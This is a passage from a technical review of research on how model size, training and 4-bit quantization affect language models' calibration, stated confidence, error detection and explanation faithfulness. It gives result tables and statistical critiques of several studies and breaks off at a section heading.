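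Kadavath and colleagues also trained their models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to answer correctly. The training target was the share of correct answers among 30 samples for each trivia question. After training on trivia alone, larger models were generally better at ranking arithmetic, programming and story-completion questions by this likelihood. Even at 52B, AUROC ranged from 0.93 on arithmetic to 0.61 on story completion, and calibration on these new tasks was often poor. Because these predictions require extra training, the size trend also reflects how well each model learns from it.

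### Stated confidence in small models

The results are less encouraging when models state their confidence as a number. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven instruction-tuned models from three families. The Llama models come from two releases, Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) and Llama 3.1 (8B).

Each model gave an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,271 science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen used another 200 questions from each benchmark to fit corrections to the confidence. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from, the right option always came first, so a model that always picked the first letter would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before running any model.

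| Model | Accuracy, ARC | ECE, ARC | AUROC, ARC | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | ECE, TruthfulQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.337 | 0.497 | 0.522 | 0.224 | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.665 | 0.210 | 0.492 | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.750 | 0.229 | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.879 | 0.043 | 0.579 | 0.692 | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.918 | 0.023 | 0.655 | 0.785 | 0.129 | 0.629 |
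| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.264 | 0.546 | 0.531 | 0.248 | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.635 | 0.240 | 0.533 | 0.416 | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.758 | 0.164 | 0.538 | 0.507 | 0.401 | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.255 | 0.687 | 0.516 | 0.237 | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.726 | 0.224 | 0.544 | 0.412 | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.892 | 0.068 | 0.509 | 0.671 | 0.262 | 0.640 |

Calibration error falls with size in every family on both benchmarks, except for a small increase from the 1.5B to the 3B Qwen model on ARC. Yet the median stated confidence is between 0.80 and 1.00 for all 22 combinations of model and benchmark. Shen concludes that larger models are better calibrated because their accuracy rises towards a nearly fixed confidence, not because they hedge more.

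ARC, the exception, fits this account. The sum of accuracy and calibration error, which again approximates average confidence, is 0.88 for the 1.5B model and 0.98 for the 3B model. Confidence therefore appears to have risen by 0.10, slightly more than the 0.09 rise in accuracy.

Platt scaling, a simple correction, removes the advantage in calibration. It fits a logistic curve, with a slope and an intercept, that converts stated confidence into an estimated probability of being right. After Shen fitted it on 200 questions, the calibration error on ARC was 0.022 for the 0.5B Qwen model and 0.033 for the 14B one. The fitted curves always rise, so the ranking of answers, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same.

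AUROC improves with size in Qwen2.5, by 0.13 on ARC and 0.15 on TruthfulQA. The standard error for test sets of this size is roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so the improvement is unlikely to be noise. The Llama models stay near chance at every size. Gemma 3 improves on TruthfulQA but not on ARC, where the 12B model answers 89% of questions correctly but has an AUROC of only 0.51.

**How the correction depends on the questions.** Shen also tried temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number $T$:

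$$\hat{c} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence as a fraction, $\hat{c}$ the corrected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Values of $T$ above 1 pull every confidence towards 0.5. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best $T$ was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A stated confidence of 0.95 stays at 0.95 on ARC but drops to 0.58 on TruthfulQA, with the same weights at the same precision. For Gemma 3 4B, the best values were 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA. The best $T$ may vary less between datasets when confidence is measured from token probabilities. After Kadavath and colleagues tuned their models with human feedback, calibration looked very poor, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three evaluations.

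Temperature scaling can't calibrate some small models because it can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. If a model's confidence is always above 0.5 and it is right less than half the time, its calibration error stays above 0.5 minus its accuracy. The search for $T$ hit its upper limit of 100 for eight of the 22 combinations, all involving models of 3B or less, so those points aren't meaningful in a chart of fitted temperature against size.

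Shen then asked which models could answer without human review if at most 20% of those answers may be wrong, with a statistical guarantee at the 95% level. Three combinations of model and benchmark qualified. On ARC, Qwen2.5 14B would answer 99.8% of the questions with 8.1% wrong, compared with 8.2% overall, so using its confidence to select answers barely reduced the error rate. On TruthfulQA, the same model would answer 43.6% with 14.2% wrong, compared with 21.5% overall, so selecting by confidence helped more. Qwen2.5 7B on ARC was closer to the first case, answering 93.3% with 10.8% wrong, compared with 12.1% overall.

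The smallest Llama model is hard to compare with the others. Only 28% of its replies followed the requested format and 72% contained a confidence that Shen could recover, whereas the other ten models gave a usable confidence more than 99% of the time.

All the models ran in the default quantized builds of Ollama, a program for running models locally, so these are size effects among quantized models. Precision may also vary across the default builds. Their files ranged from 0.4 to 9.0 GB. If those are the 0.5B and 14B models, the small one has about 6.4 bits per parameter and the large one about 5.1, although the 6.4 is rough because the file sizes are rounded. A small model that keeps more bits per parameter would be somewhat better protected against rounding errors from quantization than the larger models.

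### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, asked for a decision instead of a number. The paper is another single-author preprint by the independent researcher who ran the seven-model comparison above. Twenty models worked through 524 questions in six tasks. On five of the tasks they answered each question and then chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer. Cacioli's main measure is the withdraw delta:

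$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right})$$

A model that withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a delta (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) of 30 percentage points, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.65.

One task, with 90 questions, specifically tests self-monitoring. Cacioli compared three families on it and found three different trends. The averages over all five tasks look different again:

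| Model | Withdraw delta, self-monitoring task | Withdraw delta, mean of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 235B | 21.8 | 23.1 |
| Qwen Coder 480B | 11.2 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.4 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Gemma 1B | 18.3 | not stated |
| Gemma 12B | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 27B | 16.7 | 10.9 |

In the five-task average, Qwen's decline disappears, and Gemma's delta, which is flat on the self-monitoring task, falls by about half between 12B and 27B. Only GPT-5.4 shows a trend in the same direction on both measures.

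The data are too thin to support Cacioli's reading of the three trends as evidence against a universal relation between size and self-monitoring. Suppose a model gets 18 of the 90 questions wrong and withdraws 40% of those answers and 10% of the right ones. The standard error of its delta is then about 12 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 17. The whole decline in Qwen is 19 points. Even if three models were equally good, their deltas would rise or fall steadily with size one time in three by chance. Cacioli put each question to each model only once, so the order can't be checked against a second run.

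The largest Qwen model specializes in coding, which could explain its low score on the self-monitoring task. Excluding that model leaves only two in the Qwen trend. OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of the GPT-5.4 models. Their names indicate an order, but nobody outside the company can tell how much larger one is than another, or whether they differ mainly in size. Cacioli ran every model through a hosted platform, Kaggle Benchmarks, and does not report the precision at which any of them ran. If a provider served its largest model at fewer bits than its smaller ones, the models differed in both size and precision.

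The withdraw delta also mixes how well a model detects its errors with how readily it withdraws answers. Suppose a model has an internal signal that is normally distributed for both wrong and right answers, with the same spread but a mean one standard deviation higher for right answers. If the model withdraws an answer whenever the signal falls below the midpoint between the two means, it keeps 69% of its right answers and 31% of its wrong ones, a delta of 38 points. If it withdraws less readily and keeps 95% of its wrong answers, it also keeps almost all of its right ones, and the delta falls to about 5 points even though the signal is equally good.

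That reluctance varies with post-training. The reasoning version of Qwen 80B kept at least 95% of its answers and had a mean delta of 1.5 points, compared with 29.5 for the Instruct version of the same size. This 28-point gap is larger than any difference between sizes in the table. Cacioli calls the trends "architecture-dependent" but acknowledges that differences in training could equally have produced them.

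### Ratings of internal states

Researchers can also ask a model to rate its own state rather than its answers. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, had models hold ten-turn conversations and rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. The study compared these ratings with a probe, a direction in the network's activations that distinguishes, for example, happy from sad responses. This tests whether larger models' ratings better reflect their internal states, but it bears on confidence only indirectly, because a rating isn't right or wrong in the way an answer to a trivia question is.

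An early version of the study suggested that larger models' self-ratings agree more closely with probe readings, at least for some states. In Llama models of 1B, 3B and 8B parameters, the rank correlation between the self-rating and the probe rose from 0.48 to 0.66 to 0.93 for wellbeing, and from 0.19 to 0.80 to 0.96 for interest. For focus and impulsivity, the correlation peaked at 3B and was close to zero or negative at 8B.

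The revised version covers three Llama and four Gemma models, from 1B to 27B, and reaches a more negative conclusion. The association between the rating and the state just before the question did not change with size in either family. The association with the state after the question rose only in Llama, where it was highest at 3B. Larger models distinguished their own state from the user's somewhat better, and their ratings of different states were less alike, but the ratings did not become more specific to the state the question asked about.

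One possible reason for the change is that the revised analysis adjusts for turn number. If both the rating and the probe score drift during a conversation, they will correlate across turns even when neither follows the other. Martorell found more drift in larger models, so an unadjusted correlation could grow with size for this reason alone.

All the models in the revised study ran at 4 bits, so its result, like Shen's, applies to size differences among quantized models. Martorell notes that quantization could have affected both the probes and the ratings.

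### What else changes with size

Models in one family usually share a developer, tokenizer, chat template and broad design, but several other things tend to change with the parameter count.

**Training tokens per parameter.** Kadavath and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens, so the text available per weight fell steeply with size:

| Model | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
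| 800M | about 1,060 |
| 3B | about 280 |
| 12B | about 71 |
| 52B | about 16 |

When all the models in a family are trained on the same amount of text, the trend across sizes shows the effect of adding weights. If the developer gives larger models proportionally more text, the trend shows the combined effect of more weights and more training. Both are reasonable to measure, but the results may differ. The ratio of training text to weights also matters for precision, because models trained on more text per weight may degrade more when quantized.

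Small models in a family are sometimes made partly from larger ones. According to the *Llama-3.2-1B* model card, Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning, which removes parts of a larger network, and then used distillation to recover the lost performance. During pretraining, Meta used the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets for each token. These outputs gave the small models direct information about uncertainty because they include a probability for every possible next token, while ordinary training text shows only the token that came next.

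Distillation from larger models could improve the small models' token probabilities beyond what their size would suggest, and so flatten a size trend. Its effect on stated confidence is less clear, since later tuning also shapes what a model says about itself. The studies by Shen and Martorell both use Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B and Llama 3.1 at 8B. Their comparisons of 3B with 8B are therefore also comparisons of a pruned student with one of its teachers, and neither study can separate the effect of this difference from that of size.

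The amount of training text is also unusual. Meta reports up to 9 trillion tokens for each of the two small models, or up to 7,300 tokens per parameter for the 1B model and 2,800 for the 3B model.

**Depth and width.** A transformer, the usual type of language model, can grow by adding layers or by making each layer wider. Leaving out the weights that represent the vocabulary, a common approximation puts the parameter count at

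$$N \approx 12\,L\,d^2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width. Quadrupling the parameters takes twice the width or four times the layers. A deeper network has more successive steps in which to compute a confidence, while a wider one can carry more information at each step, so there is little reason to assume that both routes affect self-assessment equally. Developers generally increase both together, which leaves the parameter count as a summary of two changes.

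A developer may post-train each model size with different data or a different number of tuning rounds. Even an identical procedure can affect sizes differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning harmed the calibration of small models more than that of larger ones. Meta describes its post-training for Llama 3.2 as similar to that for Llama 3.1, with several rounds of supervised tuning, selection among sampled answers and training on preferences. Any remaining differences could still affect stated confidence, which shifts easily.

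### What Pythia controls

Pythia, a family of base models from the research group EleutherAI, removes some of these confounds. Its models trained on the same public data in the same order, so at any given point in training, the small and large models had seen exactly the same text. If the large one recognizes its errors about a subject and the small one does not, the difference can't be due to the large one having seen more text about it. Researchers can also search the data to see how often a fact appeared.

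In the Pythia models, tokens per parameter still fall as size increases, by a factor of 29 from 410M to 12B, and depth and width still vary. The larger limitation is that these are base models. They are suitable for measuring token probabilities, and perhaps P(True) with examples in the prompt, but not for testing stated confidence or decisions to withdraw an answer, because both depend on following instructions.

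Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared Pythia with three other model families on a related property: whether a model's uncertainty while writing its own text matches its average loss on human text. On Wikipedia articles and stories, a tenfold increase in size left the mismatch about the same in Pythia and Llama 2 but reduced it by about a quarter in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. On code, the same increase reduced the mismatch by about 37% in the two older families and 55% in the two newer ones.

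Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families benefit from changes in their training data, especially a late stage with cleaner and less varied text. They cannot check this because Pythia is the only one of the four families with public training details. Their measure covers generated text, not confidence in answers, but the same problem would arise for either. Pythia has the best controls, but it was trained with an older recipe, and its size trend differs from those of the families that people are more likely to use.

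### How far a result from one family reaches

A trend within one family can show that larger models do better under that family's recipe. In Shen's Qwen2.5 results, for example, the larger models at Ollama's default precision more reliably rank their right answers above their wrong ones on both benchmarks. This comparison also includes the effects of any other changes Alibaba made between the sizes.

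The same results can't establish that self-assessment generally improves with size. The number of families tested matters more for that claim than the number of questions or sizes. Testing Qwen2.5 on another 10,000 questions would give a more precise estimate for Qwen2.5 but wouldn't explain the near-flat Llama line. To test the general claim, researchers need more families with known training histories, and they need to control the numerical precision at which they run each one.

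## Full-precision models paired with their 4-bit copies

The most direct way to isolate precision is to quantize one trained model and compare the copy with the original. Both versions share the same architecture, training, tokenizer and chat template, so these can't explain a difference in their confidence. Pairing also reduces noise. A hard question is usually hard for both versions, so the change in confidence on each question varies less than the confidence itself.

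The design still has weak points. GPTQ and NF4 are both nominally 4-bit but leave different rounding errors, so a result for one may not hold for the other. The copy may also answer differently from the original, and then the two sets of confidence scores describe different answers. Finally, researchers often download a ready-made copy, which may come from a slightly different version of the model.

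### Confidence in the correct option

In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) explained the loss from quantization through a model's own probabilities, which to their knowledge no one had done before. They used GPTQ to make 4-bit copies of 13 models: five BLOOM models, six OPT models, Mistral 7B and LLaMA 7B. Each model answered six multiple-choice benchmarks without solved examples. Its confidence in an option was the probability it gave to the option's text, divided by the total for all the options.

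The table gives the average probability of the correct option on two of the benchmarks, in percent, and its change after quantization, in percentage points.

| Model | ARC-Easy, original | Change | HellaSwag, original | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M | 44.0 | −1.6 | 31.5 | −0.4 |
| BLOOM 1.1B | 47.3 | −2.1 | 34.5 | −0.8 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 51.2 | −1.9 | 37.5 | −1.0 |
| BLOOM 3B | 54.3 | −2.2 | 41.3 | −0.9 |
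| BLOOM 7.1B | 59.1 | −1.3 | 46.2 | −1.0 |
| OPT 125M | 40.1 | −1.0 | 29.0 | −0.4 |
| OPT 350M | 41.0 | −0.3 | 32.0 | −0.2 |
| OPT 1.3B | 52.3 | −1.5 | 41.5 | −1.0 |
| OPT 2.7B | 55.6 | −1.7 | 45.8 | −0.7 |
| OPT 6.7B | 60.6 | −0.5 | 50.4 | −0.6 |
| OPT 13B | 62.4 | −0.3 | 52.2 | −0.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.8 | −1.1 | 61.1 | −1.4 |
| LLaMA 7B | 70.2 | −5.2 | 56.8 | −3.1 |

The probability fell in every pair, usually by one or two points. LLaMA 7B lost far more than the other three models of about its size, so the choice of model mattered more here than the parameter count. The loss also does not shrink steadily with size, and in OPT it is largest at 1.3B and 2.7B. The smallest models may lose little because they start close to chance. OPT 125M starts at 29% on HellaSwag, where guessing among four options gives 25%.

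Proskurina and colleagues also measured the distance between the probabilities that each full-precision model and its 4-bit copy gave to the correct options. In most families, this distance was smaller for larger models, with LLaMA again the exception. Rounding therefore seems to disturb larger models less, but a disturbance doesn't necessarily make self-assessment worse.

They report that quantization generally raised calibration error. For example, BLOOM 1.1B's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell by 2.3 points but its average confidence fell by only 0.2, so its calibration error rose by 2.2. As with the size trends in the previous section, the error changed because accuracy changed while confidence barely did.

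The calibration errors reported for the three two-option benchmarks look unreliable. A model's calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. On XStory, one of these benchmarks, Mistral 7B had an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 79%, a gap of 16 points, but the reported error is 5 points. On BoolQ, the error equals average confidence minus about 37.8 points for nearly every model, whatever its accuracy. The calculation apparently compared confidence with something other than the model's accuracy. The four-option results don't have this problem, so they can support the general finding.

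### Why close calls move most

When Proskurina and colleagues sorted answers by the original model's confidence, those with low confidence had changed most after quantization. Much of this pattern follows from how a model turns its internal scores, called logits, into probabilities. With two options, A and B, the probability of A is

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the two logits. Suppose rounding the weights lowers the gap between them by 0.4 on two different questions:

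| | Gap before | $p_A$ before | Gap after | $p_A$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Confident answer | 4.0 | 0.98 | 3.6 | 0.97 |

The same disturbance changes the probability by 0.10 for the close call and by less than 0.01 for the confident answer. For small disturbances, the change is proportional to $p_A(1 - p_A)$, which is largest at $p_A = 0.5$ and approaches zero as $p_A$ nears 0 or 1. Rounding could therefore produce the finding even if it affected the model's processing of uncertain and easy questions equally.

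In a close call, a model can switch from A to B after quantization and have a confidence of 0.55 in its chosen option both times, so average confidence can stay the same while answers change. BLOOM 7.1B fits this pattern on HellaSwag. Its average confidence in its chosen option was 96.3% before and after quantization, while the average probability of the correct option fell by one percentage point.

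Small shifts at high confidence can still change the AUROC for error detection, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If many answers have confidences between 0.97 and 0.99, a shift of 0.01 can move one answer past hundreds of others.

### Mostly small shifts, or impaired calibration

Two papers from 2025 appear to disagree about how much quantization matters. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared 16-bit models with their 8-bit and 4-bit (NF4) copies. The comparison covered Phi-2, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, and Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B on five datasets, with each answer limited to a single token. Average confidence mostly changed little, though it tended to fall slightly at 4 bits. The exceptions were Llama 2 7B on a dataset of toxic comments, where confidence fell by 13%, and Mistral 7B on HellaSwag, where it fell by 10%.

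The same Llama copy's accuracy on the toxic comments fell by 14%, roughly in line with the drop in its confidence. A model that becomes worse at a task should also become less confident.

Changes in calibration error varied by model. The error rose or stayed level in both Qwen models and tended to fall in Mistral 7B. In Llama 2 7B, results were mixed at 4 bits, but the error was consistently lower at 8. Using fewer bits did not always do more harm, since the 8-bit copy of Phi-2 lost 17% of its accuracy on film reviews, a larger drop than any Singh and Sajjad report at 4 bits. They conclude that quantization causes no substantial change in confidence or calibration overall, which is fair as an average but does not describe the exceptions.

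Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, reach a more negative conclusion. They compared Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with 4-bit copies made with GPTQ and with bitsandbytes, on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. They measured confidence both as the probability of "yes" when they asked the model whether an answer was correct, much like P(True), and as the confidence the model stated after seeing alternative answers. Calibration worsened in 41 of 48 comparisons.

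Half of the 48 comparisons apply a second measure to the same scores as the other half, so they are not 48 separate pieces of evidence. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The Brier score changed by less than 3% in every Mistral comparison, but rose by up to 36% for Qwen and 48% for Llama.

One of the pairs may differ in more than precision. The appendix labels the original Qwen2.5 7B "Instruct" but not its bitsandbytes copy. If the copy comes from the base model, the comparison also includes the effect of instruction tuning, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found to be large.

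The quantization method probably explains part of the disagreement between the results. On ARC-Challenge, the Brier score for Llama's stated confidence rose by 48% with GPTQ but only 3% with bitsandbytes, the library Singh and Sajjad used throughout. The confidence signals also differed, as Singh and Sajjad took the probability of the answer itself, while Zhong and colleagues asked the model for a separate judgement afterwards, which rounding can also affect.

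Zhong and colleagues also pooled the answers from all their models and had every model rate the whole pool. The original and the copy therefore rated the same answers, so a fall in the copy's accuracy can't make its calibration look worse. But a model that rates other models' answers isn't assessing itself. A copy might get worse at judging answers in general and still identify which of its own are likely to be wrong, or the reverse.

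All of these papers rely on average confidence and calibration measures, so they leave open whether the 4-bit copy is worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. The matched pairs from Tao and colleagues do have AUROCs, but they include no 4-bit copy smaller than 14B.

### The bound and the repair

The second measure that Zhong and colleagues use is one they introduce, the upper bound calibration error (UBCE). It is the average confidence in wrong answers plus the average shortfall from full confidence in right ones, with each part weighted by its share of the answers. This equals the average distance between confidence and correctness:

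$$\text{UBCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |c_i - a_i|$$

UBCE is never below the Brier score, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 can't make it larger. It is also never below the expected calibration error, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin in that measure but not in UBCE.

UBCE usefully separates errors on right answers from errors on wrong ones, but it has a serious flaw as a measure of calibration because it rewards exaggerated confidence. For questions that a model answers correctly 60% of the time, an accurate confidence of 0.6 gives a UBCE of 0.48. A confidence of 1 every time is much less accurate but gives 0.40, which is a better score. A 4-bit copy can therefore improve its UBCE by becoming overconfident.

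Zhong and colleagues prove that UBCE is at most the cross-entropy between confidence and correctness, a standard training loss. Lowering this loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the calibration error, which motivates their repair. They leave the quantized weights unchanged and insert 256 trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, before the model's input. They train only these vectors, using questions and answers from the two benchmarks and labels for whether each answer is correct.

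The repair lowered the errors in 38 of 48 comparisons. For Mistral, the Brier score of the yes-or-no signal fell by 35% to 43%, but for Qwen, the UBCE of the same signal rose by 40% to 53%. The repair did not always beat temperature scaling and isotonic regression, another simple correction, although Zhong and colleagues say it does so on every metric. With the bitsandbytes copy of Mistral on ARC-Challenge, the Brier score for stated confidence was 0.286 after the repair, against 0.251 and 0.248 for the simpler methods.

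It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from undoing the damage from rounding. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the UBCE of stated confidence was 0.666 in the original and 0.253 in the repaired GPTQ copy, so the soft prompt evidently taught the model something the original lacked. A fair test of recovery would give the full-precision model the same training, which the published comparison doesn't do. The soft prompt also changes the answers. The accuracy of the bitsandbytes copy of Mistral on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.56 to 0.72.

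*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) proposes selecting the sample text for quantization so that the copy keeps the original's confidence behaviour. A simpler precaution is to set any confidence threshold using the copy that will run. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), going from 16 to 4 bits lowered three models' accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 2.8 to 3.7 points, but thresholds set at the matching precision still kept the error rate below the chosen limit.

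### Does a larger model lose less?

The evidence covering the widest range of model sizes concerns accuracy. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) quantized instruction-tuned models from 1B to 405B parameters and ran them on 13 datasets in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*. The table shows the newer Llama models' average scores over six established benchmarks, with changes in points. It gives two values for GPTQ where Lee and colleagues tried two software packages.

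| Model | 16-bit | FP8 | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.8 | −0.1 | −5.7 | −10.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2 | +0.1 | −1.8 | −1.3, −2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3, −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.9 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

At 4 bits, the 1B model lost much more accuracy than the others, and the two largest lost almost none. On grade-school mathematics, the 1B model's accuracy fell from 33% to 18% with AWQ and to 8% with GPTQ. FP8 caused no comparable loss at any size. SmoothQuant, another 8-bit method, did well on the smaller models but lowered the 405B model's MMLU score by 10.7 points and its average over six harder benchmarks by 12.1 points.

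The 4-bit trend is also less consistent on the harder benchmarks, where the 405B model lost 5.0 points with AWQ, mainly because its instruction-following score fell from 76 to 48. The GPTQ copy lost only about 3 points on instruction following, so this looks like a failure of one method at one size. Lee and colleagues also used different GPTQ software for the 1B and 3B models than for the larger Llama 3.1 models, though this does not affect the AWQ column. They did not measure the 405B baseline themselves.

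Lower accuracy alone raises the calibration error of an overconfident model, but it doesn't show whether the 4-bit copy still gives lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

Zhong and colleagues provide a more direct test, with six sizes of Qwen2.5 on ARC-Challenge. The table gives the UBCE of stated confidence for the original and the change in each copy:

| Qwen2.5 model | Original | GPTQ copy | bitsandbytes copy |
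|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.666 | −0.184 | −0.063 |
| 1.5B | 0.460 | +0.013 | +0.022 |
| 3B | 0.394 | +0.014 | −0.036 |
| 7B | 0.357 | +0.084 | +0.092 |
| 14B | 0.436 | +0.007 | +0.021 |
| 32B | 0.187 | −0.003 | +0.002 |

The figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the degradation exists at all sizes. Quantization improved the score of the smallest model and hardly changed that of the largest. Only the 7B model clearly got worse, and even that result is doubtful. In the main comparison, the same measure, for the same model, benchmark and signal, changed by only 0.2% with bitsandbytes and −1.6% with GPTQ. Here it rose by about 26% and 24%. A different pool of answers might explain the difference. As they stand, these results are not evidence that calibration loss steadily rises or falls with model size.

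### How long the model trained

Even a clear trend across model sizes could have a cause other than size. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports that post-training quantization does more damage the more text a model was trained on. Beyond some point, extra training makes the quantized model worse, even though the same training should help at full precision.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) estimates how fast the damage grows, using checkpoints that EleutherAI saved while training the Pythia models. Comparing one model with itself at different stages varies the training text but not the size. The increase in prediction loss from quantization follows

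$$\Delta_q \text{Loss}(D) \approx b \cdot D^{0.53}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $b$ is a constant. Doubling the training text therefore raises the damage by about 45%.

An invented example shows why this matters for the interaction between size and precision. A developer trains a 2B and a 7B model on the same 10 trillion tokens, and 4-bit quantization raises the loss by 0.10 in the small model and 0.05 in the large one. It looks as if size protects against rounding. But the small model has seen 5,000 tokens per parameter and the large one about 1,400. Had the developer stopped the 2B model at the same ratio, after 2.9 trillion tokens, the formula would put its damage at

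$$0.10 \times \left(\frac{2.9}{10}\right)^{0.53} \approx 0.05$$

which is the same as for the 7B model. The whole interaction could then come from the smaller model's longer training relative to its size.

This assumes that the exponent from Pythia applies to models trained on far more text than the checkpoints behind the fit, which go up to only about 206 billion tokens. Stopping early would also make the 2B model weaker at 16 bits, so the example is not a reason to train small models less. It means that a table of two sizes and two precisions can show an interaction without establishing whether the number of weights causes it.

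This could explain the Llama results above, because the 1B model, which lost the most accuracy, probably also saw far more text per parameter than the 3B model. Both models were made using pruning and distillation, which could also affect their sensitivity to rounding in ways that neither scaling law covers. The same uncertainty applies to any loss in the 2B Qwen2-VL model that Ferdous quantized.

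Both scaling papers measure prediction loss. Their findings plausibly extend to self-assessment, since a larger disturbance to the probabilities should also disturb confidence, but this needs to be tested separately.

### Explanations from quantized models

A model can also report on its own answers by explaining them. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama 3 at 8B and 70B and in Qwen2.5 at four sizes from 7B to 72B, each with 4-bit and 8-bit copies. The models either explained an answer in words or produced a counterfactual, a minimally edited question that should change the answer. Quantization lowered the average quality of the explanations by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness, meaning how well they reflect the model's actual reasoning, by up to 3.9%.

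In a user study, 48 people rated explanations from three of the Qwen models for trustworthiness and coherence, and they rated those from the quantized copies up to 8.5% lower. Wang and colleagues also had other language models rate the same explanations. Those ratings showed no significant agreement with the human ones, so automatic scoring would have missed the effect.

One of the faithfulness tests adds a hint to the prompt that biases the model towards an answer and checks whether the explanation acknowledges the hint. The average score fell by 3.4 points, or by about 1.6 points without Qwen2.5 14B under 4-bit GPTQ. That copy dropped from 90% to 42% on one dataset and by similar amounts on the other two.

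Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models preserve faithfulness better. On the hint test, this holds for Llama, where the average drop was 5.7 points at 8B and 3.0 at 70B, but the Qwen2.5 models at 7B, 32B and 72B all lost between 0.5 and 0.7 points. These results are only indirect evidence about error detection, because an explanation can be faithful when the answer is wrong.

### When training anticipates the rounding

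Everything so far concerns post-training quantization. In quantization-aware training, the developer trains the model further while simulating the rounding, so that the weights adapt to it. The resulting model usually loses less accuracy, but it is no longer a rounded copy of the original, so a comparison between the two includes the effects of the extra training.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) includes such a pair, Gemma 3 12B with and without quantization-aware training. The task tests whether a model can remember who produced a word. The model either repeats a word from the user or makes up its own, and later judges where the word came from and states its confidence. Failing to repeat the user's word correctly counts as a reading hallucination.

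In the first experiment, which tested one word pair at a time, the two versions did not differ significantly in reading hallucinations (p = 0.24). In the second, the model worked through a series of pairs in one conversation before any judgement, and the odds of a reading hallucination were 2.64 times as high for the version with quantization-aware training. If the ordinary version misread 10% of the words, the version with quantization-aware training would misread about 23%.

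Ranjan and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the first experiment. For the 12B pair, the earlier difference was small and could easily be noise, so there was little to reverse. The 27B pair, however, showed a large difference in favour of quantization-aware training in the first experiment. Because the sign of the effect depends on the model and the task, neither result establishes the effect of low precision in general.

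The bit widths are also uncertain. All the models ran through Ollama, whose default builds were quantized in Shen's study, and the description of the models gives no bit width for the ordinary version. Both models in the pair may have run at about 4 bits. If so, the odds ratio of 2.64 would mostly reflect the additional training. Separating the effects of training and precision would require running the retrained model at 16 bits and comparing it with both the original at 16 bits and its own 4-bit copy.

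## One Llama model in two number formats

Few of the paired comparisons above measured error-detection AUROC. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, another single-author preprint by Cacioli, measures it for one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at 16 bits and at Q5_K_M, which uses about 5.7 bits per weight. It reports that the M-ratio changed drastically between the two formats while the AUROC stayed stable. The published numbers show this contrast, but it is much weaker evidence about precision than the paper suggests.

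### A training experiment that found nothing

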